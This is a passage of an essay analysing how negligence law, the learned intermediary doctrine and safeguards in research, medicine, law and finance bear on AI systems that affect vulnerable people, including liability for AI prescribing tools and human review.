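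*Withers* is consistent with *Paris*, even though Paris had also carried on with the work. Goggles would have protected Paris while he kept working, whereas by Devlin's account the only further precaution in *Withers* was to take the job away. Together, the cases suggest that an institution should first take the cheap precautions that leave a person's choices open, and can then let an adult decide about the remaining risk.

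This applies to AI only to the extent that the person has a real choice and understands the risk. An adult with a chronic illness who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes but still finds it useful is in much the same position as the worker in *Withers*. A provider that refused to discuss her illness with her would be acting like the schoolmaster. But she can only accept a risk she knows about, and a fluent, confident answer gives her less warning than the worker got from the rash on her hands. A welfare agency that suspends payments automatically cannot rely on *Withers*, because a claimant cannot decline to have the software assess her. *Withers* also does not apply to a newborn or a man with advanced dementia.

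### A million users

The number of people an AI system reaches makes the argument from *Haley* much stronger. If 1 person in 500 is blind and pedestrians pass at random, there is about a 14% chance that none of the first 1,000 people to pass a trench will be blind. If an AI system has a million users, about 2,000 of them will be blind, and the chance that none are is effectively zero. A condition that affects 1 person in 100,000 will probably affect about ten of those users.

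A provider on that scale can therefore foresee almost every kind of vulnerability, including the rare susceptibilities that the Lords thought the electricity board could ignore. Foreseeability then does little to narrow the duty, so most of the limit has to come from *B*, which depends heavily on whether the provider pays for a precaution once or every time someone uses the system.

Under the formula, large providers may owe their users fixes that small ones do not. Suppose 2,000 of a million users have a condition that gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £100,000 injury from the software. The expected loss is two injuries, or £200,000, so a one-off change that removed the danger for £100,000 would be worth making. A company with a tenth as many users would pay the same amount to prevent an expected loss of only £20,000, so it would not owe its users the change.

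Human review is different because its cost grows with the number of users. If each user receives one answer and a review costs £1, checking all the answers costs £1 million, five times the loss it could prevent. Checking only the answers given to the 2,000 people at risk costs £2,000, far less than that loss. Review is therefore worth its cost only if the provider can identify those people. (These figures are invented and assume, generously, that review catches every error.) Identifying them also has drawbacks, including the loss of privacy. The Post Office's fence protected blind people without anyone having to identify them. A provider that can build an equally general protection into its software has little excuse for relying on review.

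### The formula applied to human oversight

The AI governance lawyer Nanda Min Htin uses the Hand formula to criticise laws that simply require a human in the loop (*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* online digest). Htin argues that the reviewer often cannot catch the system's mistakes and ends up as a "liability sponge". After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide.

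Htin proposes three duties. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, for example by having a judge record her reasoning before she sees a risk score, and by training staff on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them. After an unexplained harm, the court would presume negligence unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Deployers and developers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures to a central database, which would give courts better estimates of *P*.

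The duties are sensible, but the formula supports them less firmly than Htin suggests. In Htin's example, a hospital uses AI to find tumours from patterns no doctor can see. Htin says that because the doctor cannot verify the output, *B* approaches infinity and the calculation breaks down. But this is true of only one precaution, checking each result by eye. The hospital could also order a second test, compare the tool's results with later biopsies, or stop using it on patients for whom it performs poorly, and the burden of each is finite. The electricity board made a similar mistake when it treated a duty to blind pedestrians as a duty to guard against everything, although a two-foot fence would have been enough for Haley.

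Elsewhere Htin writes that if a deployer skips cheap design steps and serious harm follows, the breach will be "mathematically evident". But this leaves out *P*. A deployer does not owe even a cheap precaution if the accident was extremely unlikely or if the precaution would not have prevented it, and the accident itself does not establish how likely it was or whether the precaution would have worked. Htin warns against this kind of hindsight earlier in the article. In arguing for duties on developers, Htin also compares their costs with the combined cost of oversight by every user, which he labels *P* × *L*. But oversight by users is another burden, so the comparison is between two values of *B*. It may well show that the developer can prevent the harm more cheaply, but it does not show that anyone was negligent.

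The duties Htin proposes do not vary with who would be harmed. Compliance with a recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care. In *Paris*, Stepney council could have offered similar evidence, since it followed the normal practice of the trade, but it lost because that practice was not good enough for a man with one eye. A court that gave too much weight to general standards could remove the protection *Paris* gives vulnerable people in cases about AI systems. This risk would be smaller if the standard required developers to estimate *P* and *L* separately for the groups most likely to suffer harm, and if the failure database recorded who had been hurt.

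### Who pays, and how much a loss counts

The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, regardless of who bears each. Stepney council would have paid for the goggles, but it was Paris who lost his sight. If goggles had cost £3 a year instead of £2 in the example above, the council could have saved that money without being negligent under the formula, leaving Paris with an expected loss of £2.50. This is efficient in economic terms, but Paris gets none of the saving. Htin acknowledges that some scholars reject this economic view of negligence in favour of corrective justice, which concerns what one person owes another for wronging them.

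Part of *B* can also fall on the vulnerable person. *The Right to Live in the World* describes a Pennsylvania case in which the court held a blind man negligent as a matter of law for walking without a cane, a guide dog or a companion. A notice telling users to check every answer from an AI system similarly shifts the burden to them. Checking takes little effort for a pharmacist but a great deal for someone who is ill, frightened and unable to tell a good source from a bad one.

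The same injury can also produce very different values of *L*, because courts usually base part of the damages for a serious injury on lost earnings. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 and prevents a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone can never work again. For a person who would have earned another £1.6 million, it prevents an expected loss of £16. For someone who would have earned £400,000, it prevents an expected loss of £4, so the formula requires the safeguard only for the higher earner. A retired person loses no wages, and a newborn has no career from which to estimate them. Requiring more care for people with higher earnings is the reverse of what a prioritarian would recommend.

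In the formula, *L* need not mean lost wages. The Lords decided *Paris* by considering how bad it is to go blind. An institution that uses the formula to plan its reviews could give the same injury the same value for everyone, or give extra weight to people who are worse off. It should also count the consequences of a loss, such as the rent a claimant without savings misses when her payment is late. Negligence law may not help her much, because courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

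Even a correct value of *L* affects a company's behaviour only if injured people claim. Htin suggests that insurers effectively apply the formula when they set premiums, but premiums reflect the claims insurers expect to pay, which may be far less than the harm. Suppose a review costs £4 and prevents an expected loss of £10. If three in five injured people recover their full losses, skipping the review costs the company £6 in expected claims, so it saves money by reviewing. If only one in five does, because the others never learn that software made the mistake or cannot afford a lawyer, skipping the review costs £2, which is less than the review itself. The standard of care is the same in both cases, but the company has a financial reason to meet it only when enough injured people can sue.

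## When warning a doctor is enough: the learned intermediary doctrine

A company that sells a dangerous product must normally warn the people who will use it. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, however, American courts let the manufacturer meet this duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A federal appeals court coined the name "learned intermediary rule" in 1966 (Hall, 2004, *Reimagining the Learned Intermediary Rule for the New Pharmaceutical Marketplace*). Many AI systems also reach the affected person through a professional, so their providers could try to rely on warning only that professional.

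Suppose a blood thinner is more likely to cause bleeding in patients with weak kidneys. The manufacturer tells doctors about the risk, usually in the printed information that comes with the drug. The doctor weighs it against her patient's risk of a stroke, decides whether to prescribe, and tells him what he needs to know to accept or refuse. If she forgets to mention bleeding and he bleeds, he can sue her but not the manufacturer. If the manufacturer left the risk out of its information, he can sue the manufacturer for failing to warn her. Justice Groban (2024) explained for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* that even this failure does not create a separate duty to warn the patient. The manufacturer also does not have to mention negligible risks or risks that doctors already know about.

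The doctrine covers only claims that the manufacturer failed to warn, so it is no defence to a claim that a batch was contaminated. Etkin and Joralemon (2026) point out in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that it also does not set the doctor's duties, which come from the law of malpractice and informed consent. The doctrine is American, and Xu notes that the civil-law systems of EU countries have no exact equivalent.

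Courts have given several reasons for the rule. A doctor knows the patient's history and can tell which of a drug's risks matter for that patient, who relies on the doctor's judgment anyway. Manufacturers once had no practical way to reach patients. A long technical list of side effects might also frighten a patient into refusing a lifesaving drug.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included the rule in section 6(d) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Courts can adopt a Restatement, but it is not itself law. Under section 6(d), a drug or device is not reasonably safe if the manufacturer fails to give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The manufacturer must warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that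 position.

The learned intermediary doctrine does not require a manufacturer to warn a vulnerable patient more directly than anyone else. West Virginia's highest court, in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007), identified a 1948 New York case as the first decision of this kind. A thirteen-month-old child had died after receiving more than the recommended dose of a prescription suppository. The New York court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer because it saw no reason to think that a doctor would prescribe the drug without knowing the proper dose. Its reasoning did not depend on how little of the drug a baby can tolerate.

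Under this doctrine, the doctor is the one who adjusts care to the patient's vulnerability. A manufacturer that knows its drug is especially dangerous to babies must tell doctors so, and malpractice law then requires the doctor to allow for the baby's weight and kidney function. If no doctor does this, nothing else in the arrangement adjusts care to the baby.

### Clinics where nobody weighed the risk

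Glynn Richard Davis caught polio after taking an oral vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in the 1960s. The US Surgeon General had recommended limiting mass programmes with that type of vaccine to children, and Davis was 39. A jury found for the manufacturer, Wyeth, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968). The law classed the vaccine as a prescription drug, yet the clinic gave it to anyone who came, without a doctor weighing the risk for each person. Wyeth therefore had to warn the recipients itself or require its buyer to do so.

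In 1970 a nurse at a county clinic in Mission, Texas, gave a child, Anita Reyes, two drops of polio vaccine with no doctor present. About two weeks later Anita had polio. Her mother, who had a seventh-grade education and mainly spoke Spanish, had signed a form that released the state from liability but contained no warning. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), another appeals court held that Wyeth should have made sure someone warned her. The court ruled against Wyeth because it had ample reason to foresee that nobody would weigh the risk for Anita, not because Mrs Reyes was badly placed to find out about the risk herself.

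A nurse was present in both Mission and Philadelphia. In the Philadelphia case, *Mazur v. Merck & Co.*, Judge Scirica (1992) had to decide whether a nurse could count as a learned intermediary. In February 1982, pupils at a Philadelphia school lined up in the gymnasium to see a registered nurse. She checked each child's permission form against her records, looked for signs of illness and told a technician which vaccine to give. Each child took three to four minutes on average to get through the line. One of them, Lisa Mazur, developed SSPE, a fatal brain disease. Merck's leaflet associated SSPE with about one in a million doses of measles vaccine and with 5 to 10 in a million cases of measles.

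The trial judge had accepted the nurse as an intermediary. She was experienced, had read an information sheet about the vaccine at least twice and had reviewed every child's records. Scirica disagreed. She could not prescribe drugs, had no training in weighing the risks and benefits of a vaccination, and did not know that SSPE was a possible complication. She did not ask the children what medicines they were taking. Borrowing a phrase from *Reyes*, Scirica wrote that an intermediary needs "a knowledge of both patient and palliative", and that she had too little of either. (Scirica also doubted that any nurse could qualify in Pennsylvania, although courts elsewhere have accepted nurses.)

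Merck still won, because the court held that it had acted reasonably in relying on the Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Merck had sold the vaccine to the CDC, a federal agency, on condition that it take steps to ensure either that a doctor judged each patient's case individually or that families received a warning they could understand. The CDC wrote an information sheet, and nurses sent it home with the children. Lisa's mother said she never received it. She had told the school that Lisa had already had the vaccine and that she would not consent to another. Even a duty to warn patients directly requires only reasonable steps, and some families will never get the warning.

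The type of facility where a patient is treated makes little difference to whether the rule applies. An overview for practitioners on Mondaq, a legal-news site, describes a case in which a doctor at a Veterans Administration clinic saw a walk-in patient and prescribed a drug. The rule protected the manufacturer because the doctor had taken charge of the patient's care.

### Advertising, and the case for keeping the rule

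By the 1990s manufacturers were reaching patients through advertising, on which they spent $1.3 billion in 1998. The following year, New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* that the doctrine does not protect a manufacturer that advertises a drug directly to consumers. The court said the old law rested on "images of health care that no longer exist" and cited a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients, only a third of whom had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking.

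The court in *Karl* went further and rejected the doctrine altogether. Nancy Gellner's doctor had prescribed her Propulsid and given her free samples, and she died suddenly on the third day. The manufacturer said it had warned the doctor, who should not have prescribed the drug to someone with her other illnesses and medicines. The doctor said the warnings were inadequate. The court thought ordinary rules for dividing liability between defendants could settle such disputes. It also reasoned that if manufacturers could warn patients under all the exceptions to the doctrine, they could warn patients in general. Justice Starcher, who agreed, conceded that patients in an emergency room or in surgery can hardly read warnings, so the medical staff have to decide for them. Medical staff also have to decide for a newborn, who cannot read warnings either.

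The refusal ended in 2016, when a West Virginia statute, *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, took effect and adopted the doctrine as a defence. Reed Smith, a law firm that defends drug and device manufacturers, now counts some judicial or statutory support for the doctrine in all 50 states, and 40 jurisdictions where the highest court or a statute has adopted it.

Reed Smith argues that manufacturers can offer patients only general information, which would conflict with a doctor's advice about a particular patient. The argument is strongest for "off-label" prescriptions, which are for uses the regulator has not approved. By one estimate, these make up 21% to 50% of all prescriptions, and they are especially common in cancer care and paediatrics. A parent may find nothing useful about a baby's dose in a leaflet written for adults, or may be alarmed by a risk the doctor has already allowed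 for.

This is a good argument for having a doctor explain the risks, but a weaker one for excusing the manufacturer when the doctor doesn't. The patients in that 1997 survey would probably have been better off if they had also received a short, plain warning. When the patient is a baby, though, a parent reading a leaflet is a poor substitute for a competent prescriber, and abolishing the doctrine would not provide one.

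*Himes* kept the rule but gave more weight to the patient's choice. Michelle Himes had severe depression that at least nine drugs had failed to relieve, and her doctor gave her electroconvulsive therapy 26 times. She says it left her with permanent brain damage and amnesia, and that nobody had warned her of more than short-term memory loss. Somatics, which made the device, argued that her doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The court held that she could still establish causation by showing that her doctor would have passed the warning on and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment despite his advice.

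Boranian (2024), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, says this test will lead to "outright speculation", and jurors do have to imagine a conversation that never took place. But under the test Somatics wanted, a patient's right to refuse treatment would not have mattered once the doctor had decided on it.

*Himes* left open the harder question of what happens when a doctor doesn't read the manufacturer's warnings. At the hearing, the lawyer for Somatics claimed that the doctor had never read anything the company sent him, and argued that a stronger warning therefore could not have made a difference. If courts accept that argument, a patient can lose her claim against the manufacturer because her doctor did not read its warnings. A patient whose doctor approves AI recommendations without reading them could face the same problem.

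### AI behind the doctor, or in place of one

Etkin and Joralemon apply the doctrine to AI prescribing advice by asking whether a clinician stands between the system and the patient. If a hospital builds AI into its records system to suggest doses or flag drug interactions, the doctor still decides, and the doctrine may protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. If a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no intermediary and the basis for that protection disappears. Which form of liability would then apply is unsettled, although a federal court let a product-design claim against a chatbot company proceed in 2025. Utah is testing a narrower arrangement in which the platform Doctronic renews certain prescriptions.

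Patients also bring a chatbot's advice back to the doctor, or act on it without telling her. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of it. Etkin and Joralemon argue that malpractice law may soon require doctors to ask about this. Doctors should already ask what a patient is taking, but he may not mention a drug he has stopped or is considering on a chatbot's advice. In a survey of nearly 1,700 doctors, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI.

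There is a strong case for asking one extra question, because it takes a few seconds and could prevent a serious injury. But it doesn't help people who turn to a chatbot because they have no doctor, and some of them are among the patients most vulnerable to a bad answer.

Warnings about AI systems are harder for doctors to use than warnings about drugs. Suppose the developer tells doctors that 2% of the tool's doses are wrong. A doctor cannot combine that figure with what she knows about her patient, because she does not know which doses are wrong. She would have to work out every dose herself, which removes much of the reason for having the tool. A warning that the developer tested the tool only on adults is far more useful, since she can see that her patient is a baby. Yet most of the labels that Zapotoczny and colleagues examined did not mention age.

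Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts may deny injured patients compensation because judges trust too much in the FDA's oversight of the device and the doctor's expertise. In Tschider's view, the FDA lacks expert knowledge of AI and is moving towards less rigorous intervention. The worst case for the patient is an error that no reasonable doctor would have caught. The malpractice claim fails because the doctor was careful, and the failure-to-warn claim fails because the developer gave the doctor a general warning. The patient would then have to prove some other defect in the software, which is difficult without access to the developer's records.

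### Liability that rises with autonomy

Xu argues that generative AI does not fit the doctrine's assumptions at all. The doctrine presumes that the doctor is well placed to judge the product's risks for her patient, but she may be less able than the developer to detect when a language model has invented a guideline and cited it fluently. The rule's practical justification, that patients were hard to reach by post, does not apply to hospital software either.

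Xu's main example, a composite rather than a real case, is an 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. A model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day, with a fabricated justification. The prescribing information calls for half that dose if a patient meets two of three criteria for age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. A busy doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

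The example supports Xu less than it seems to. The doctor only needed to compare three numbers with the drug's label, which would take about a minute and require no understanding of the model. Her problem was that she had too little time and the paragraph was convincing. An opaque system is a much greater obstacle when no such label exists, as with the tumour-finding tool in Htin's example.

Xu proposes making liability depend on how far a system acts without meaningful human review. Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has enough time and information, is competent to judge the output, and does not simply accept everything.

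| What the system does | Who would be liable under Xu's proposal |
|---|---|
| Summarises records or drafts routine messages | The hospital |
| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician must approve | The clinician and the developer, in proportion |
| Triggers treatment with no meaningful review | The developer, under strict liability, with a later division among the others responsible |

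When a clinician must approve the output, part of the liability would move to the developer if three conditions are met: the output was wrong and could cause harm, it came with invented sources or false confidence, and a competent clinician could not reasonably have checked it under normal working conditions. The doctor who prescribed apixaban might well remain liable because of the third condition.

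A clinician's signature alone would not keep a system in the shared category. If clinicians accept more than 95% of its recommendations, Xu would require a review of whether it acts alone. Acceptance is a crude measure, however. Suppose a tool gets 98% of doses right and its reviewer catches every mistake. She accepts 98% of the doses, which triggers the review. If another tool gets only 90% right and its reviewer misses four in ten of the mistakes, she accepts 94%. That does not trigger a review, although 4% of all patients get a wrong dose. Xu calls the threshold provisional and would weigh it with other evidence, but the share of wrong doses that reviewers catch would be a better guide.

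Xu thinks the doctrine fits worst when the patient is a child. Paediatric data is scarce. A wrong dose that would look absurd for an adult can also look plausible for a child, so the doctor is less likely to notice the error. Parents might question the dose on the child's behalf, but they usually have no clinical training. Xu also cites a test in which a general-purpose model got about 83% of difficult paediatric cases wrong. Newer models have done better, but the argument does not depend on that result.

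Xu would therefore set the acceptance threshold lower for children and keep audit records until the patient has grown up and the time limit for suing has passed. Developers could earn a presumption that their product was not defective by meeting eight conditions, including independent testing and incident reports. They would have to publish separate figures for children, and a tool tested only on adults would not qualify when a hospital used it on a child. This is one of the few liability proposals that directly tie the required level of care to the patient's vulnerability. It gives developers a reason to test on children, though some may exclude children instead.

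### Intermediaries outside medicine

The doctrine applies to prescription drugs and medical devices, so a company that sells risk scores to courts or fraud software to a welfare agency cannot simply invoke it. For other products, American courts use a related rule, the sophisticated user doctrine, which sometimes lets a manufacturer leave warnings to a knowledgeable buyer. Hall explains that the main difference is that courts presume almost automatically that a doctor was an effective intermediary for drugs, whereas for other products they examine whether it was appropriate to rely on the buyer.

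Hall wanted courts to examine drug cases in the same way, and this closer examination also suits AI better. "A human reviews the output" can describe a specialist with an hour to spend or a clerk with hundreds of cases in a queue. Courts could sensibly ask the questions from *Mazur* about either reviewer: what she knew about the person, what she knew about the product's dangers, and what she did on the day. An AI provider would also find it harder than Merck did to say that it could not foresee how reviewers would work. If the provider can see from its software's approval records that reviewers spend four seconds on each case, it has reason to know that nobody is weighing the risk.

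Marketing should also count in judging whether a warning is enough. In 1973, according to Mondaq, California's Supreme Court upheld a finding that a drug company had promoted an antibiotic so heavily that its warnings to doctors no longer worked. An AI provider undermines its own warning in a similar way if it tells officials that its system is more accurate than they are, but asks them in small print to check every result.

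The analogy is weakest where the affected person has no choice. According to Groban, the doctrine is meant to help patients make an informed decision about treatment, and a doctor owes a duty to the patient. An official who approves the suspension of a welfare payment works for the agency that is suspending it, and the claimant cannot refuse. If the software company had warned the agency that its calculations fail for people with irregular earnings, that would be a reason to blame the agency more and the company less, but the warning would not help a claimant with no savings pay her rent.

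## Extra safeguards in medicine, research, law and finance

Liability law mostly deals with people who have already been hurt. Researchers, doctors, lawyers and banks also have rules that apply before anyone is hurt, for dealing with people too young, ill or confused to protect their own interests. Most of the people who wrote these rules were not thinking of AI, but they too had to decide whom to protect, how much, and who should check.

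### Risk limits in research

Part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46) sets rules for research on people that HHS, the US health department, conducts or funds. An institutional review board, usually a committee at a university or hospital, must approve each study before it starts. Subpart A applies to everyone. Subpart B adds protections for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, subpart C for prisoners, and subpart D for children. HHS explains in its answers to researchers' questions that these protections accumulate, so a study of pregnant teenagers has to satisfy both B and D.

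An adult may volunteer for a study that carries some risk and offers her nothing, as long as the board finds the risk reasonable in view of what researchers could learn. A young child cannot make that choice, so subpart D limits the risk. In a study of kidney disease in ten-year-olds, collecting urine samples would probably count as minimal risk, roughly the level of everyday life or a routine check-up, and the board could approve it even if the children gained nothing. A trial of a new drug that might help them has no fixed risk limit, but the expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance between them must be at least as good as with the available alternatives.

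The rules are stricter when a procedure carries more than minimal risk and does not help the child. Suppose the team wants each child to spend a morning on a drip, to measure how well the kidneys filter a dye. If the board thinks this exceeds minimal risk, it can approve the test only if the risk is a "minor increase" over minimal, the experience resembles what these children already go through as patients, and the study is likely to produce vitally important knowledge about their disease. The board could not approve the same test on a healthy comparison group, because those children have no disease to learn about. Only the head of HHS could do that, after consulting experts and inviting public comment.

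One parent's permission can be enough for the urine samples or the drug trial, but the drip requires permission from both parents if both are available. The child must normally agree too, and failing to object does not count as agreement. A board can waive the child's agreement if the child is too young to consult, or if the study offers an important benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere. It can also waive parental permission, for example in research on abused children, if it provides another suitable protection. A ward of the state in a study like the drip test must have an advocate with no ties to the researchers or to the organisation acting as guardian.

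HHS rules in the 2017 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibit biomedical and behavioural research on prisoners unless it is of a listed kind. The review board must include a prisoner or someone qualified to represent prisoners. Boards that regularly review studies of other vulnerable groups must consider adding members who have worked with those groups.

These rules depend on how a board judges risk, and boards disagree. Seema Shah and colleagues surveyed 188 board chairs for a 2004 study in the medical journal *JAMA*. Of these, 23% rated an allergy skin test on a child as minimal risk, 43% as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% as riskier than that. How well the rules protect a child may therefore depend on which hospital runs the study. Rules that sorted AI systems into "low" and "high" risk for vulnerable people would probably have the same problem unless they included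 worked examples.

### Age for the dose, understanding for the consent

Ordinary medical treatment needs no committee's approval. Hospitals protect sick children mainly by providing separate wards, separate dosing references, and doctors, nurses and pharmacists trained in paediatrics. Children get this specialist care because of their age alone. The training may or may not also help staff catch an AI system's errors.

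Consent depends more on the individual than dosing does. In *Gillick v West Norfolk* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if she understands enough about what it involves. An English hospital may therefore calculate a thirteen-year-old's dose as it would for any child of her weight, but let her consent to the treatment herself.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adult patients in England and Wales can make their own decisions. Staff can set this presumption aside only for a particular decision, when an impairment of the mind or brain leaves a patient unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. They must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, and an unwise choice does not prove that she lacks capacity. If she cannot decide, they must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive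 options. If she faces serious treatment and has no family or friends to consult, the health service must normally bring in an independent advocate. Under the Care Act 2014, English councils must also make enquiries if an adult with care needs may be suffering abuse and cannot protect herself because of those needs.

### A lawyer and her client's son

American lawyers have a similar rule. Rule 1.14 of the American Bar Association (ABA) model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only where a state adopts them, used to cover clients with "diminished capacity". The ABA's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026) records that on 9 February delegates replaced this with a rule on clients with "decision-making limitations", meaning those who have substantial difficulty understanding or evaluating information, or making or communicating decisions, even with appropriate support.

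Suppose a man phones a lawyer about his 84-year-old mother, who has dementia. She wants to sell her house, and he wants control of her money. Under the comments on the new rule, reproduced in the State Bar of Michigan's *Proposed Amendments to Michigan Rule of Professional Conduct 1.14 and Its Comments* (2026), the lawyer should first establish who the client is. If it is the mother, the lawyer should see her alone where possible and take instructions from her, not her son. Plain language, a familiar room or a better time of day may be enough to let her decide. The lawyer should ordinarily not rely on the diagnosis alone, and should consider factors such as whether she can give reasons for her decision and whether the sale fits her long-standing values.

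The lawyer may take protective action only if she reasonably believes that the mother has decision-making limitations, is at risk of substantial harm, and cannot adequately act to address it. She should generally choose the least restrictive step. If the son asks a court to appoint a guardian and his mother objects, her lawyer must not support his request. The lawyer must also limit what she tells other people, because raising doubts about a client's abilities can lead the client to lose legal rights or even be involuntarily committed.

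The old model rule had the same three conditions, so in that respect the blog post *ABA approves amendments to Model Rule 1.14* (2026) is fair in saying that the analysis stays essentially the same. But the old wording, which appears in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.14*, named appointing a guardian as a possible protective step, and some lawyers read this as encouragement. Nina Kohn, a law professor who helped draft the change, says in the ABA Journal's *Model Rules changes aim to help avoid ableism* that guardianship should be a last resort. The new wording would make more difference in Michigan, where the existing rule does not require a risk of substantial harm before a lawyer seeks a guardian. Bloomberg Government's *ABA, State Bars Urging Attorneys to Pivot From Guardianships* reports that the state bar's assembly voted unanimously to adopt the new wording, but Michigan's Supreme Court must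 still approve it.

### Customers whom a bank barely knows

A bank has far more customers than a lawyer has clients and knows much less about most of them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms. Its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (FG21/1, 2021) defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA treats vulnerability as a spectrum with four drivers: poor health, life events such as new caring responsibilities, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and low capability, such as poor numeracy.

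The FCA wants vulnerable customers to get outcomes as good as everyone else's. Its guidance does not require firms to take any specific step, but the Consumer Duty, a set of binding rules in force since July 2023, requires them to monitor customers' outcomes, identify groups that are doing badly and address the causes.

This only works if firms measure the right things, and many do not. The FCA surveyed 725 firms for *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) and looked more closely at how 29 firms monitored outcomes. Most of the 29 could not show that they did this effectively for vulnerable customers. Firms also have trouble identifying these customers. Only four in ten consumers with a characteristic of vulnerability had told any financial provider about it. Almost half of the firms with retail stockbroking clients had not identified any vulnerable customers,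 but they probably had some, since 53% of British adults had at least one such characteristic in October 2020.

An average over all vulnerable customers can also hide much worse outcomes for some of them. In the FCA's consumer research, 15% of vulnerable people said they had failed to get the information they needed from a firm, compared with 13% of other people. Among people who combined poor health, a negative life event and low resilience, the figure was 32%. The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (July 2026) describes firms that still pooled all their vulnerable customers, including one that said the numbers were too small to split.

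In one example of good practice from that review, a firm that sells high-risk products uses software to flag customers who deposit a lot of money relative to their declared income. Staff then review each flagged customer. They may close the account of someone who is trading with borrowed money, check on the welfare of someone who deposits often, or find that a customer's wider finances make the risk acceptable.

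Another firm has an AI chatbot that looks for keywords suggesting vulnerability and passes those customers to the right team as a priority. After the firm introduced in-app chat and then added the AI, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes over six months. Response time does not measure how many vulnerable customers the chatbot missed, and someone who is confused may never type one of the keywords.

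Identifying vulnerable customers also does little good unless the firm then helps them. Tuahene's *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* (2026) reports that when the FCA asked firms how they adapted their products for vulnerable people, many instead described how they identified them. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes good practice and areas of improvement* (2026) lists more useful responses from the same review, including waived fees and alternative ways to reach a service.

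### The four systems compared

| Field | What triggers the safeguard | What changes | Who must approve | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on children (US) | Membership of a group: anyone below the legal age of consent | How much risk the study may carry | The review board, one or both parents and usually the child; the head of HHS in exceptional cases | The board's findings and the parents' documented permission |
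| Medical treatment (England) | Age for specialist care; individual assessment for capacity | Who treats the patient, the dose, and who consents | The patient if able; otherwise a parent, or staff acting in an adult's best interests | Medical notes, including the reasons for finding incapacity |
| Legal practice (ABA model rule) | The lawyer's assessment of the individual | More support for the client; protective action if three conditions hold | The client; for most protective steps, the lawyer alone; a court for a guardian | No special record, but the lawyer must tell the client about protective action |
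| Finance (UK) | Characteristics that the firm notices or the customer discloses | Product design, customer service and monitoring | Nobody outside the firm | Data on vulnerable customers' outcomes |

Of these four fields, only research requires an independent committee to approve the plan every time. That is feasible for studies, which take months to prepare, but not for every call to a bank. It is also not feasible for every output of an AI system that produces thousands a day, but a committee could approve the system before anyone used it on vulnerable people.

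### Labels that cover too many people and too few

The research rules rely heavily on group labels, which critics have long called both too broad and too narrow. The labels stereotype group members who need no special help, and they do nothing for a desperate patient who belongs to no listed group. In the best-known version of this criticism, *The Limitations of "Vulnerability" as a Protection for Human Research Participants* (2004), Carol Levine and colleagues argued that the labels also distract from dangers in the study itself.

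Levine and colleagues accepted that some people need the special protections already in law, but they also wanted boards to look harder at certain kinds of study, such as the first human trials of a new scientific advance, regardless of who took part. An institution could likewise require closer review of any AI system that is new or whose errors it cannot reverse.

The FCA's figures illustrate the complaint about breadth, since no bank can assign a specialist team to 53% of adults. But a hospital would be foolish to assess each newborn before deciding that newborns need special doses. A group rule seems justified when nearly everyone in the group shares the feature that creates the danger and it is easy to tell who belongs. Age meets both conditions for drug doses in newborns, but it is a poor guide to whether an 84-year-old understands the sale of her house, so the lawyer has to talk to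 her.

### The harm of leaving people out

Rules that make it hard to do research on a group can leave its members with treatments untested on them. In the 1950s, doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses that their immature livers could not clear. Burns, Hodgman and Cass reported in 1959 that premature babies who received it died about three times as often as those who received no antibiotics. The federal rules on research with children did not cause this, because they did not yet exist, but the case shows that when a treatment isn't tested in a study, patients still face its risks in ordinary wards, where nobody is counting the deaths and staff may not notice the pattern.

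Protective rules contributed to the gap in trial evidence for women. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised drug companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it withdrew that advice only in 1993. In 2020 the first large trials of Covid vaccines excluded pregnant women. When the vaccines arrived, pregnant women had to decide whether to take them without trial results, although Covid was more dangerous for them than for other women of their age.

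Lawmakers and ethicists have since moved towards including vulnerable people in research, with safeguards. Since 1997 American law has given companies six extra months of market exclusivity for testing drugs on children at the FDA's request, and since 2003 it has required paediatric studies of many new drugs. The 2018 version of subpart A dropped pregnant women from its examples of vulnerable subjects, though subpart B still protects them.

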